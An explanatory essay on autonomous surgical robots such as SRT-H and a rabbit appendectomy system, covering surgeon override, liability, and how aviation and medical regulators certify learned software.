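SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. ZME Science's *AI powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports that it corrected itself about six times per procedure. Videos on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) show some of these corrections. In one, the clip applier moves toward both tubes at once, and the planner's correction redirects it to a single tube.

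The robot still paused for people to load clips and to swap the clip applier for scissors, routine tasks that a nurse would normally do.

In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H moved its instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly than an expert surgeon, but took nearly 41% longer on this part of the operation. Both used instruments modified not to clip or cut, so that they could work on the same organs. The comparison therefore did not test how well their clips would hold.

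Eight successes in eight trials still allow a failure rate of up to 31% at 95% confidence, by the formula for tests with no failures. Counting the 136 completed tasks instead of the eight gallbladders gives an upper limit of about 2.2% per task, but at that rate 31% of 17-task procedures would still fail.

A robot's developers would need about 1,000 procedures without a failure to show by testing alone that it fails no more often than surgeons injure the bile duct, which happens in about three of every 1,000 operations. This comparison may be too strict, since a supervising surgeon could correct some failures before they hurt anyone. But the eight trials did not test how well a surgeon can do that.

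Axel Krieger, who leads the research at Johns Hopkins, called the result "a proof of concept" in Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, which is a fair description. According to ZME Science, he also told Reuters that the work moves towards robots that "truly understand surgical procedures". That claim goes further than the evidence from the tests, which show that the software can carry out a fixed sequence and recover from small mistakes.

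### What the pig organs could not test

The setup that Hansen and colleagues describe was much easier than an operation on a patient:

| Pig organ outside the body | Living patient |
|---|---|
| No circulating blood | A torn artery bleeds and can hide everything from the camera |
| A rack and a third robot arm hold the organ still | Breathing moves the organs |
| Two separate, uncrossed tubes | The artery may branch or cross the duct |
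| Extra cameras on the instruments | Often only the main camera fits |

Kim's team changed the robot's starting position and used red dye to imitate blood, and the robot still worked. But the dye only changes the colour of the tissue, whereas real blood can well up from a cut and cover the tube that the robot needs to clip.

The most important limitation may be that Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs because the artery crossed the duct or branched. If a similar share of people had such anatomy, it would affect about 75,000 US patients a year. Excluding these organs made the task easier, much as leaving out pressures between 65 and 75 mmHg made low blood pressure easier to predict. A hospital could use the robot only on patients with ordinary anatomy, but a surgeon would then have to recognise the exceptions before the robot starts.

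Robots also still need a surgeon for repairs, such as the stitches that may be required if a clip slips or a duct tears. *SutureBot* (2025) provides 1,890 recorded demonstrations for training robots to pick up a needle, pass it through tissue and tie a knot. It reports that nobody had yet shown a real robot completing that whole sequence fully autonomously.

### Operations on living animals

Other robotic systems have operated autonomously on live animals, but SRT-H has not. In 2022, the STAR system joined pieces of intestine in live animals, using hand-engineered planning and markers on the tissue. In 2025, another team trained software in a simulator and used it in a live animal for three assisting tasks, including placing clips.

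The most relevant recent experiment is by Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. Several of them work for Rosota, a company in Seoul. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of removing the appendix from four live rabbits. They trained software on these recordings and let it control two robot arms in four other live rabbits.

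The robot removed the appendix in three of the four rabbits. Once the surgeon had positioned the instruments, the software took 15 to 34 seconds to grasp the appendix, lift it and cut it with an electrically heated instrument. All four rabbits survived the one-week observation period.

The surgeon and the software shared control. The surgeon pressed a key to tell the software which phase of the operation it was in, because the software's estimate had matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. In the fourth rabbit, one arm started in an awkward position near the limit of its joints. A safety program stopped it before the software could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. The software completed all three operations it began, but three successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%.

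Other headlines describe robots with no autonomy. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) covers an experiment at the University of California, San Diego. According to New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery*, surgeons controlled those robots remotely throughout, which is level 1 on the scale. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI on human patients. Lasers and bone-milling robots do treat people, but they carry out plans that a surgeon approved beforehand.

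### Taking back control during a cut

A supervising surgeon has to notice a mistake before it becomes irreversible. SRT-H helps somewhat, because its planner outputs each task in words. A screen could show "clip the left tube" before the instrument reaches the tube, and the surgeon could correct the robot by speaking to it.

But the movement can be wrong even when the instruction is right, as probably happened when the clip applier reached for both tubes. The recordings also label the tubes "left" and "right". The left one is usually the cystic duct, but if it were the common bile duct, the instruction to clip the left tube would still look normal. To catch that mistake, the surgeon has to identify the anatomy without relying on the robot.

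A surgeon has very little time to stop a moving instrument. The arms that Yee and colleagues used took about 0.3 seconds to respond to a command. If the surgeon needs another second to notice a mistake and press a stop button, an instrument moving at 10 mm a second travels 13 mm before it stops, which is more than the width of the duct. At the arms' speed limit of 50 mm a second, it travels 65 mm. Faster electronics would hardly help, since most of the delay is the surgeon's reaction time.

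Stopping the robot is also quicker than taking over from it. To continue by hand, the surgeon must be at the controls, know which task the robot has reached and start from wherever it left the instruments. As the case of the fourth rabbit showed, an awkward arm position can spoil a handover even before cutting begins. During bleeding, a delay in taking over could be dangerous.

A single stop button that freezes everything may not be safe either. The right response depends on what the instruments are doing:

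| When the surgeon presses stop | Danger of simply freezing | Probably safer |
|---|---|---|
| Scissors are approaching a tube | Little | Hold still or back away |
| A clip is half closed | It may slip off or damage the tube | Hold, then let the surgeon close or remove it |
| Scissors are halfway through an artery | The artery may bleed if a clip is loose | Hold, and let the surgeon finish the cut or add a clip |
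| A grasper is pulling on the gallbladder | The tissue may tear as the patient breathes | Ease the pull gradually |
| A heated instrument is touching tissue | The burn deepens | Cut the power, then back away |

No experiment has tested these responses on SRT-H, but its training data suggest that one of the dangers is real. The research assistants relaxed their pull on the gallbladder between tasks to avoid damaging it.

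Safety checks that act before harm occurs are more promising. In the rabbit experiment, the heated instrument switched on only if several conditions were met, including that its jaws were closed, the software had requested power twice in a row, and an operator had enabled it. Requiring a second request added only 0.2 seconds. These checks prevent accidental burns, but they don't stop the software from commanding a cut in the wrong place.

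SRT-H's pauses give a surgeon a better opportunity to check its work. The robot already stops before each cut while someone fits the scissors, and the surgeon could use that time to inspect the clips and confirm which tube comes next. The rule for overriding a command in the cockpit applies here too. If a wrong cut is 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, the surgeon should refuse permission to cut whenever the chance of a wrong cut is above about 0.1%. Waiting does more harm once the scissors start to close.

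If surgeons had to approve the most dangerous steps, the robot would go back to supporting their decisions at those points. This would protect patients only if surgeons checked each time. After hundreds of correct cuts, automation bias could lead them to approve out of habit.

### Would autonomous robots relieve the shortage of surgeons?

Hansen and colleagues cite a forecast that the US will be short about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030. The shortage leads to longer hours and burnout for surgeons, and some patients wait for surgery or go without it. An autonomous robot could perform routine steps at any hour without getting tired. It might also be more consistent than surgeons, who differ in skill and have better and worse days.

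These benefits depend on how much supervision the robot needs. If a surgeon must watch throughout, a robot that takes 41% longer uses more of the surgeon's time. It saves the surgeon time only if they can do something else meanwhile, such as supervising a second operation.

Suppose one surgeon supervises three robots, and each needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least two need help at the same moment is

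3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

That is nearly two minutes in every hour. The patient can wait if the problem is a misplaced clip, but a torn artery requires a second surgeon nearby. A small hospital with only one surgeon, where the shortage does the most harm, could not run the robots this way.

Such hospitals may not even have a suitable robot. Yee and colleagues cite a study of US hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019, which found that surgeons used hand-held instruments for about three-quarters of keyhole operations in the abdomen. A conventional surgical robot weighs around 800 kg and takes up much of the operating room. The humanoid robots in San Diego weigh only 27 kg each, and a surgeon elsewhere could control them. Such robots would bring surgery to more places but wouldn't make the surgeons' work any quicker, and the delay between the surgeon's hand movements and the robot's remains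 a problem.

More modestly, the robot could do one routine step while the surgeon stays in the room. This could reduce fatigue and make clipping more uniform, but it would not reduce the number of surgeons needed. It could also take practice away from trainees. In *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026), the spine surgeon Ehsan Jazini says that teaching basic skills alongside so much technology is a major concern for training programmes. As with polyp detection, surgeons need the skill most when the robot fails and they have to take over.

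### Who is liable for a wrong cut

Congdon writes that it is unresolved who is liable when an autonomous system fails, and gives the TruDi navigation system as an example. Surgeons generally expect to take responsibility. That makes sense at level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement, but it is harder to defend if the robot makes a sudden wrong cut that nobody could have stopped.

A fairer approach would assign responsibility to whoever could have prevented the harm. If the surgeon approved cutting what was plainly the wrong tube, the surgeon would bear much of the responsibility. If the surgeon approved the right tube and the scissors then swerved, responsibility would more obviously fall on the manufacturer. A hospital that used the robot on patients whose anatomy was outside the range tested would share the blame. These are arguments about what the law should do, and courts may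 decide differently.

Even the manufacturer may be hard to identify. Guzman and colleagues point out that one company may build the robot and another the software, and that current rules leave it unclear which of them must monitor safety and report injuries. For example, a university team wrote the software for SRT-H, but Intuitive Surgical makes the robot it runs on.

Who pays also affects how carefully everyone behaves. Manufacturers have less reason to prevent rare errors if surgeons always pay, and surgeons have less reason to watch closely if manufacturers always do. Splitting the cost requires good evidence about what happened, so the robot would need to record its video, instructions, movements and every attempt to stop it. SRT-H's planner gives instructions in words, so investigators could see which task it had chosen just before the cut.

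Guzman and colleagues would assign any system that can start an irreversible action by itself to their highest risk class and require randomised trials. Patients in such a trial would need to know which steps the robot performs and who can stop it. Bile duct injuries are so rare that early trials would have to measure more common events, such as misplaced clips, bleeding and surgeons taking over from the robot.

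## How regulators approve learned software

Before a robot like SRT-H could operate on patients in the United States, its maker would have to show the FDA that it is safe enough. Software that helps fly an airliner has to satisfy the FAA or EASA. These two agencies traditionally ask engineers to explain how they built the software, line by line, and nobody can fully do that for a model that learned from data. The FDA more often asks whether a new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The European Union also has a general AI law, the AI Act, but has postponed its main duties to 2027 and 2028.

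### How aviation checks ordinary software

Engineers start by asking what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) outlines the usual process, in which they list the possible failures, rate how severe each would be, and use the ratings to decide how rigorously to develop each part. The strictness of the software checks comes from a standard called DO-178C, which has five levels:

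| Severity | What could happen | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Usual software level | Failure-free hours needed to show this by testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion | A | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 |
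| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 |
| No safety effect | Nothing that affects safety | No limit | E | None |

These rates apply to failures of a whole system, such as losing all flight controls. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will break from the record of similar pumps. But software doesn't wear out, and a mistake in it causes a failure only when a particular input arrives. DO-178C therefore sets no failure rate for code. It requires more careful work at the higher levels, with 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D, because this should leave fewer mistakes.

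Much of that work is tracing requirements to code. If a requirement says that a warning must sound when the cabin pressure falls too low, engineers must find the code that does this and test it just above and just below the limit. They also trace each piece of code back to a requirement, so that no code remains in the aircraft without one. Tests must also cover broken equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensors, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

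At level A, tests must also show that every condition in a decision can affect the result. Suppose the engines may reverse their thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttles are at idle. One test meets both conditions, and two more each break a different one. If thrust reverses only in the first test, each condition can change the result by itself.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure of software certified under this standard. This impressive record excludes cases where software correctly followed a dangerous specification, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. Tracing checks whether code matches its requirements, so it cannot show that the requirements are safe.

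### Why learned software fits badly

A neural network can pass some of these checks without giving any useful evidence. For example, the code for a network that finds runways in camera images is a short loop that multiplies, adds and switches each unit on or off. Processing a single test image runs every line. It also covers both outcomes of the only decision in the code, because some units will be on and others off. The network would therefore pass a check that tests had run all the code, even if it could not find a runway in fog.

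A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers set during training, and engineers can trace a requirement such as "find the runway" to the whole network but not to any part of it. The requirement is also incomplete, because nobody can write down what every runway looks like in pixels, which is why engineers used machine learning. The training images supply the rest of the definition. If they contain no snow-covered runways, the developers have left those out of the definition without recording the omission anywhere.

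In 2018, Congress ordered the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to plan research on certifying new technologies. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* found that existing practice had no assurance requirements for learning from data. Its later *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of the design.

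### Three billion hours without a failure

Testing alone cannot replace the missing explanation. If the software flies for T hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/T per hour, by the same formula as for a clean test record. Getting that limit down to one in a billion per hour would take about three billion hours without a failure. A test fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need about 820 years, and a safety-related change to the software would normally restart the count.

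A simulator can produce flying hours much faster, but it only covers conditions that someone thought to include. Ordinary software never gets three billion hours of testing either. Regulators accept it because they can also examine its design, but this evidence is weaker for learned software.

Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, can still provide some design evidence. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour across a large range of inputs, so researchers applied formal verification to the early ACAS Xu networks.

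Redundancy can help as well. Suppose an aircraft has two channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. With p for the failure rate of each channel and β for the share of failures that affect both,

chance that both fail ≈ p² + βp

If 1% of failures affect both channels, the chance that both fail together rises to about one in ten million, 1,000 times as high as if they failed independently. Two copies of the same network would give the same wrong answer to the same image, so a second copy protects only against broken hardware. Two different networks trained on the same images would probably also share many mistakes.

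An independent monitor is often more useful. It is a simple, hand-written program that rejects dangerous outputs from the learned part and switches to a fallback. If the learned part gives a dangerous output once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 100,000 of them, a dangerous output gets through once in a billion hours. Developers could check these rates by testing the learned part for 30,000 hours and the monitor on 300,000 dangerous outputs. This is a lot of work, but far less than testing for three billion hours. They can also trace the monitor's code in the usual way.

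A monitor only works if a simple rule can recognise danger. For example, it can compare a camera-based landing system with the airport's radio beam and reject steering that departs too far from the beam. But no simple rule can tell whether the camera has missed a small drone.

### EASA's first proposal

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it sets general standards for AI that assists people or works with them, which covers Levels 1 and 2. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* gives the subdivisions of these levels, and of the Level 3 that EASA is still exploring. The examples here are illustrations:

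| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person take in information | Highlights other aircraft on a camera image |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Recommends an airport for a diversion |
| 2A | Cooperates with a person | Flies the diversion that the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | Collaborates with a person | Shares the work of a diversion with the crew and adapts as conditions change |
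| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Drone with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Drone with no supervisor |

The amount of evidence regulators need depends on this level and, as for ordinary software, on how much harm a failure could do. EASA told Halldale that it would at first limit how critical a function AI may perform. This limit would avoid the hardest problem for now, because developers might manage 300,000 hours of failure-free testing, the figure for a major failure, but not three billion.

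The main technical requirement is learning assurance, EASA's counterpart to the traditional checks on how engineers develop software. When EASA first proposed the idea, as Aviation Today (2021) reported, it described the main difficulty as guaranteeing that a model trained on a sample of data would also perform well on data it had never seen. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), written with a company that develops AI for aircraft, lays out the work in a W-shaped sequence:

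1. Write requirements for the learned part.
2. Collect, label and check the data.
3. Choose the type of model and how to train it.
4. Train the model and check the results.
5. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. Test the converted model there.
7. Have the data and the training checked independently.
8. Check the finished part against its requirements.

Conventional software development follows a V-shaped process, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W-shaped process for learned software adds a second V because the trained model and the version on the aircraft can differ. For example, a smaller computer may round numbers more coarsely, which can change the model's output near a decision boundary.

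Developers also have to state how much worse the model might do on new data than in tests. One standard result covers a test set of n independent examples that the developers did not use in training. With 95% confidence,

error on new data ≤ error in the test + √(ln 20 / 2n)

If a network misses 1% of the runways in 10,000 test images, it should miss at most about 2.2% in new images drawn from the same mix of conditions. This guarantee no longer holds if the mix changes. Reducing the margin from 1.2 percentage points to 0.01 would take about 150 million test images.

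### Proving that the data cover enough

EASA's proposed rules require developers to define the operational domain and show that the training and test data represent it. Developers must also keep the two datasets independent, trace where the data came from and check the labels.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one method in EASA's guidance, which is to divide the operational domain into small boxes and check how much data falls into each. A runway detector's domain might include height, distance, sun angle, visibility, rain and crosswind. Splitting each of these six conditions into ten intervals gives a million boxes, so five million images would average five per box. Adding four more conditions, split the same way, gives ten billion boxes, and the same images would leave at least 99.95% of them empty.

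Some boxes can stay empty because the conditions cannot occur together, such as dense fog and visibility of ten miles. Developers must identify these boxes and argue that the network behaves sensibly in the other empty ones. According to *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, EASA specified what the operational domain must contain but gave no guidance on the format or method. Developers can therefore choose their own, but they may not find out until late in a project whether EASA accepts their choice.

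### People, ethics and the pilots' objections

The human factors rules cover the crew's role in the system. In its 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA suggests asking whether the role expected of people is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and how the developer will handle alerts, override and training. The pilots who chose Hanover overlooked the traffic even though they knew their diversion tool had gaps, so a warning in the manual would be weak evidence that crews could compensate for a tool's gaps.

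The ethical concerns in the proposal that Waller presents in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* include fairness, privacy, and the risks that people lose skills or lack the skills to work with AI. The presentation links these concerns to articles of the AI Act on risk management, data and human oversight. Loss of skill also affects safety because it leaves people less able to act as the fallback.

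In certified uses, EASA would not allow a model to keep learning during flight. Developers would retrain it on the ground and release each update through a documented process. Operators would monitor its performance in service and keep records that investigators could use.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can follow how they reach a decision. Taken literally, this would rule out most neural networks, even those that had passed mathematical checks and had a reliable monitor. The association argues more convincingly that pilots should not be blamed when an AI acts and they have no time to check it. It also wants limits on the use of pilots' data for punishment or profit, which could affect how honestly crews report problems.

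### Rules still in preparation

EASA's guidance goes further than its proposed rules. On 3 June 2026, the agency released proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper, a technical guide that prepares for regulation. The new issue covers Level 3, where the person in charge may be far away or absent (EASA, 2026). It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. EASA took comments until 12 August.

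At Level 3, developers can no longer rely on the usual safeguard against a dangerous output, a pilot who notices it. A drone that loses its radio link has to recognise the problem and land by itself, so its developer would need evidence for the fallback as well as for normal flight. Concept papers already cover Level 3, but Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals for Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, or for 3B before 2050.

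Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. By 10 September, EASA had not published its responses or its second proposal, which will apply the general standards to each part of aviation. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists 17 sets of rules to amend, including those for aircraft design, pilots, air traffic control, drones and airports. Projects can go ahead before these rules are finished because EASA already applies its concept papers through special conditions, extra requirements for a particular project when the ordinary rules do not fit.

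Developers also need a shared technical standard. EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its US counterpart SAE are writing one together, called ED-324/ARP6983. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) says the standard follows the W-shaped process and builds on DO-178C and the equivalent standard for hardware. The paper predicts that regulators will accept the standard as a way of complying with the new rules, so companies would not each have to negotiate their own method.

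EUROCAE collected comments on a full draft of the standard in August and September 2025. More than a year later, its *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027, so developers may have EASA's guidance on that subject before they have a standard method for meeting it.

### The FAA's different approach

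The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap separates learned AI, which developers freeze before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. The agency wants different methods for each because a system that adapts can become less safe than the version regulators assessed. The agency plans to start with lower-risk uses and apply what it learns to riskier ones.

The FAA also tells developers not to describe AI as if it were a person. Under its roadmap, AI can perform an autopilot's functions but cannot be a copilot or a member of the crew. EASA refers to cooperation, collaboration and "human-AI teaming". The wording could affect who takes responsibility. In the FAA's view, responsibility passes from the operator to the designer when automation takes over a task. "Teaming" could suggest that the software shares responsibility, although EASA also asks who remains responsible for each decision.

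The roadmap covers the ethics of AI only where it affects safety. For example, if software that monitors pilots' health worked better for some ethnic groups than for others, the FAA would treat that as a safety fault.

The roadmap set out principles and research priorities but no complete method for approving an AI system. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA expected to issue a policy statement in late 2024 that would ask applicants to disclose any use of AI early and discuss how to certify it.

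Research for the FAA has since moved to learned software at the strictest level, DAL A. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies an approach called overarching properties. Developers argue that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system behaves that way, and that nothing else in it causes unacceptable harm, instead of completing a fixed list of objectives. This suits a neural network better than tracing every number in it, but regulators have to judge an argument, which is harder than checking a list. The work is research and does not approve a product.

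In June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to align their approval processes for advanced technology more closely, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026). Europe's late acceptance of the ACAS Xa standard shows why closer alignment matters.

### How the FDA clears medical devices

The FDA has three main routes to market. Guzman and colleagues give surgical examples of each:

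| Route | Which devices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to a device already on sale | Proprio's Paradigm, which uses AI to guide spine surgery |
| De Novo | New, with low to moderate risk | CMR Surgical's Versius robot |
| Premarket approval | Highest risk | Perimeter's AI imaging of tissue edges in breast cancer surgery, under review when they wrote |

For 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. The two devices must have the same intended use. If the new device uses different technology, it must still be as safe and effective as the earlier one and must not raise different safety questions. Premarket approval requires evidence about the device itself, usually from clinical studies. Guzman and colleagues say this type of approval is rare for surgical AI.

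Comparing a new device with an earlier one saves time when little has changed, as with a new blade for an existing shaver, but small losses can add up over successive versions. If a polyp detector could count as equivalent while catching 2% fewer polyps than the previous version, the fifth successor could catch about 10% fewer than the original (0.98^5 = 0.90). FDA reviewers might notice the total loss, but a comparison with only the previous version would not show it.

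The earlier device may also have had little evidence behind it. The FDA cleared TruDi's third version without clinical data, partly because it resembled the second. Guzman and colleagues also criticise regulators for often accepting technical results that may not predict whether patients do better. For example, trials of polyp detection can show more adenomas found without showing fewer cancers.

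### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before it changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect safety. That could discourage a company from retraining a model whose performance is falling. A predetermined change control plan avoids this because the FDA reviews the planned changes in advance, so the manufacturer can make them without another submission.

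A plan for a sepsis alert might allow retraining once a year on data from new patients at the same hospitals. The manufacturer could agree to release the new version only if it caught at least as many cases as the old one, without raising more false alerts, on patients set aside for testing. Extending the alert from adults to children would fall outside the plan, because that would change its intended use.

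The test needs protection from repeated attempts. Suppose a version that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer trains ten such versions and tests each on fresh patients, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require a final test on patients whose data the developers had not used before. Guzman and colleagues want change plans for many moderate- and high-risk devices and warn of bottlenecks without them.

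### After sale, and when minutes matter

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days of learning about them. Hospitals also have to report, but individual doctors can choose whether to. The system works best for a visible event, such as a broken instrument. If a model gradually misses more cases of sepsis, the problem may go unreported because staff seldom know that an alert should have sounded.

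Guzman and colleagues say current rules give too little guidance on finding and correcting such drift. They propose regular monitoring with set thresholds for action, even for some moderate-risk products.

Some decision-support software avoids FDA oversight altogether. Under a 2016 law, it must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
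- It supports a health professional's decisions.
- It lets that professional review the reasons for its advice, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Polyp detection fails the condition on images, and the Hypotension Prediction Index fails the condition on signals. A sepsis alert that used only a few laboratory results might meet both of these conditions. It could still fail the final condition, because the FDA assumes that clinicians making urgent decisions have no time to review the reasons for an alert.

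The FDA does not always require a clinical trial for software it regulates. An urgent alert can reach the market through 510(k) clearance if it resembles an earlier one. The guidance determines whether the FDA reviews the software, and the amount of evidence the agency needs depends largely on the device's risk and its similarity to older products.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop it in a safe state. Oversight measures should suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

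The words "safe state" matter for a surgical robot, because a stop button that freezes its instruments during a cut might not satisfy the article. No design can give an airline pilot time to investigate a collision warning. The article's flexible wording probably allows systems that people should normally obey, but then testing has to provide the protection that human oversight cannot.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act applies directly to an AI medical device if existing device law requires an independent body to assess it. The manufacturer must then meet the requirements of both laws. For aircraft, Article 108 requires the EU to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules. An aircraft maker would therefore follow EASA's rules, and NPA 2025-07 is the first step towards them.

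The EU changed the timetable in 2026. The Council of the EU had previously described most high-risk duties as starting in August 2026 or August 2027. It approved amendments on 29 June 2026, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They took effect on 27 July, six days before the earlier deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), which also gives the new dates:

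| Type of AI | Original date | Amended date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as emergency patient triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in aircraft | Depends on aviation rules | Depends on aviation rules |

The delay postpones the Act's own requirements on data, record-keeping and human oversight by a year for medical AI, but the EU's device law still applies to these products.

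### What each sector could borrow

The two sectors differ most in the evidence they collect:

| | Aircraft software | US medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Safety analysis, traced requirements and tests | Often similarity to an earlier device, with laboratory tests |
| After an incident | Reports from crews and airlines, and independent investigators with flight recorders | Reports mainly from manufacturers, with no national equivalent of the NTSB |
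| Updates | New assurance for the parts affected | No new submission for changes within an approved plan |

Airlines also know how many flights they make, so investigators can calculate a rate. The reports about TruDi don't provide enough information to do this, but hospitals could record the number of operations at little cost.

Medical regulators make too little use of trials that measure patient outcomes. Airliner crashes are too rare to measure in a trial, which is partly why aviation regulators examine designs so closely. Kidney injury after abdominal surgery is common enough to measure. The FDA could ask for outcome data more often, at least when a device is meant to prevent a common complication.

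Aviation's strict rules also do not cover some important software, such as Flyways, which needed no approval of its own. The FAA's roadmap concentrates on aircraft and related systems, while the agency runs SMART as its own planning tool, although SMART's validation is still disputed.

EASA suggests a better dividing line for tools that approved organisations use. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently and fully checks its output, but it should need one if people rely on the output without that check. A dispatcher can check the fuel and weather on a suggested route but can't recalculate the forecast of where every other aircraft will be, so by that test the forecast should get more scrutiny than the route.

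### Slow approval and thin evidence

Companies complain that approval takes too long and that they do not know what regulators want. The FAA concedes in its roadmap that uncertainty about acceptable methods keeps AI products off the market. Makers of new electric aircraft raised similar concerns before a House subcommittee in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (2026), though they were complaining about approval of new types of aircraft, not AI. A Senate committee has since passed a bill that would make the FAA publish expected times for each stage of certifying such aircraft.

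Delay can lead to deaths as well as financial losses if it keeps a safer system out of aircraft for years, as may have happened with ACAS Xa.

Critics worry instead that products reach the market with too little evidence. *Bounding the Black Box* contrasts aviation's numerical targets with AI rules that set no measurable limit on risk. Guzman and colleagues fear that regulators will approve systems that do well on technical measures but do not help patients. They also want fast approval for low-risk tools, so regulators could ask for better evidence without asking everyone for more.

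Clear numerical criteria would partly address both complaints. For a sepsis alert, a regulator could require a minimum positive predictive value at several hospitals with different kinds of patient, counting only alerts raised before clinicians suspect sepsis. The manufacturer would know what standard to meet, and a model that only flagged patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis would fail.

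The remaining conflict is over expensive trials. A trial would need about 30,000 patients to detect a halving of bile duct injuries, and a small company could not pay for it before selling anything. A regulator could instead let a few hospitals use the product, require them to record every operation, and allow wider sales only after reviewing the results. But SMART's early expansion showed that somebody has to enforce the waiting period.
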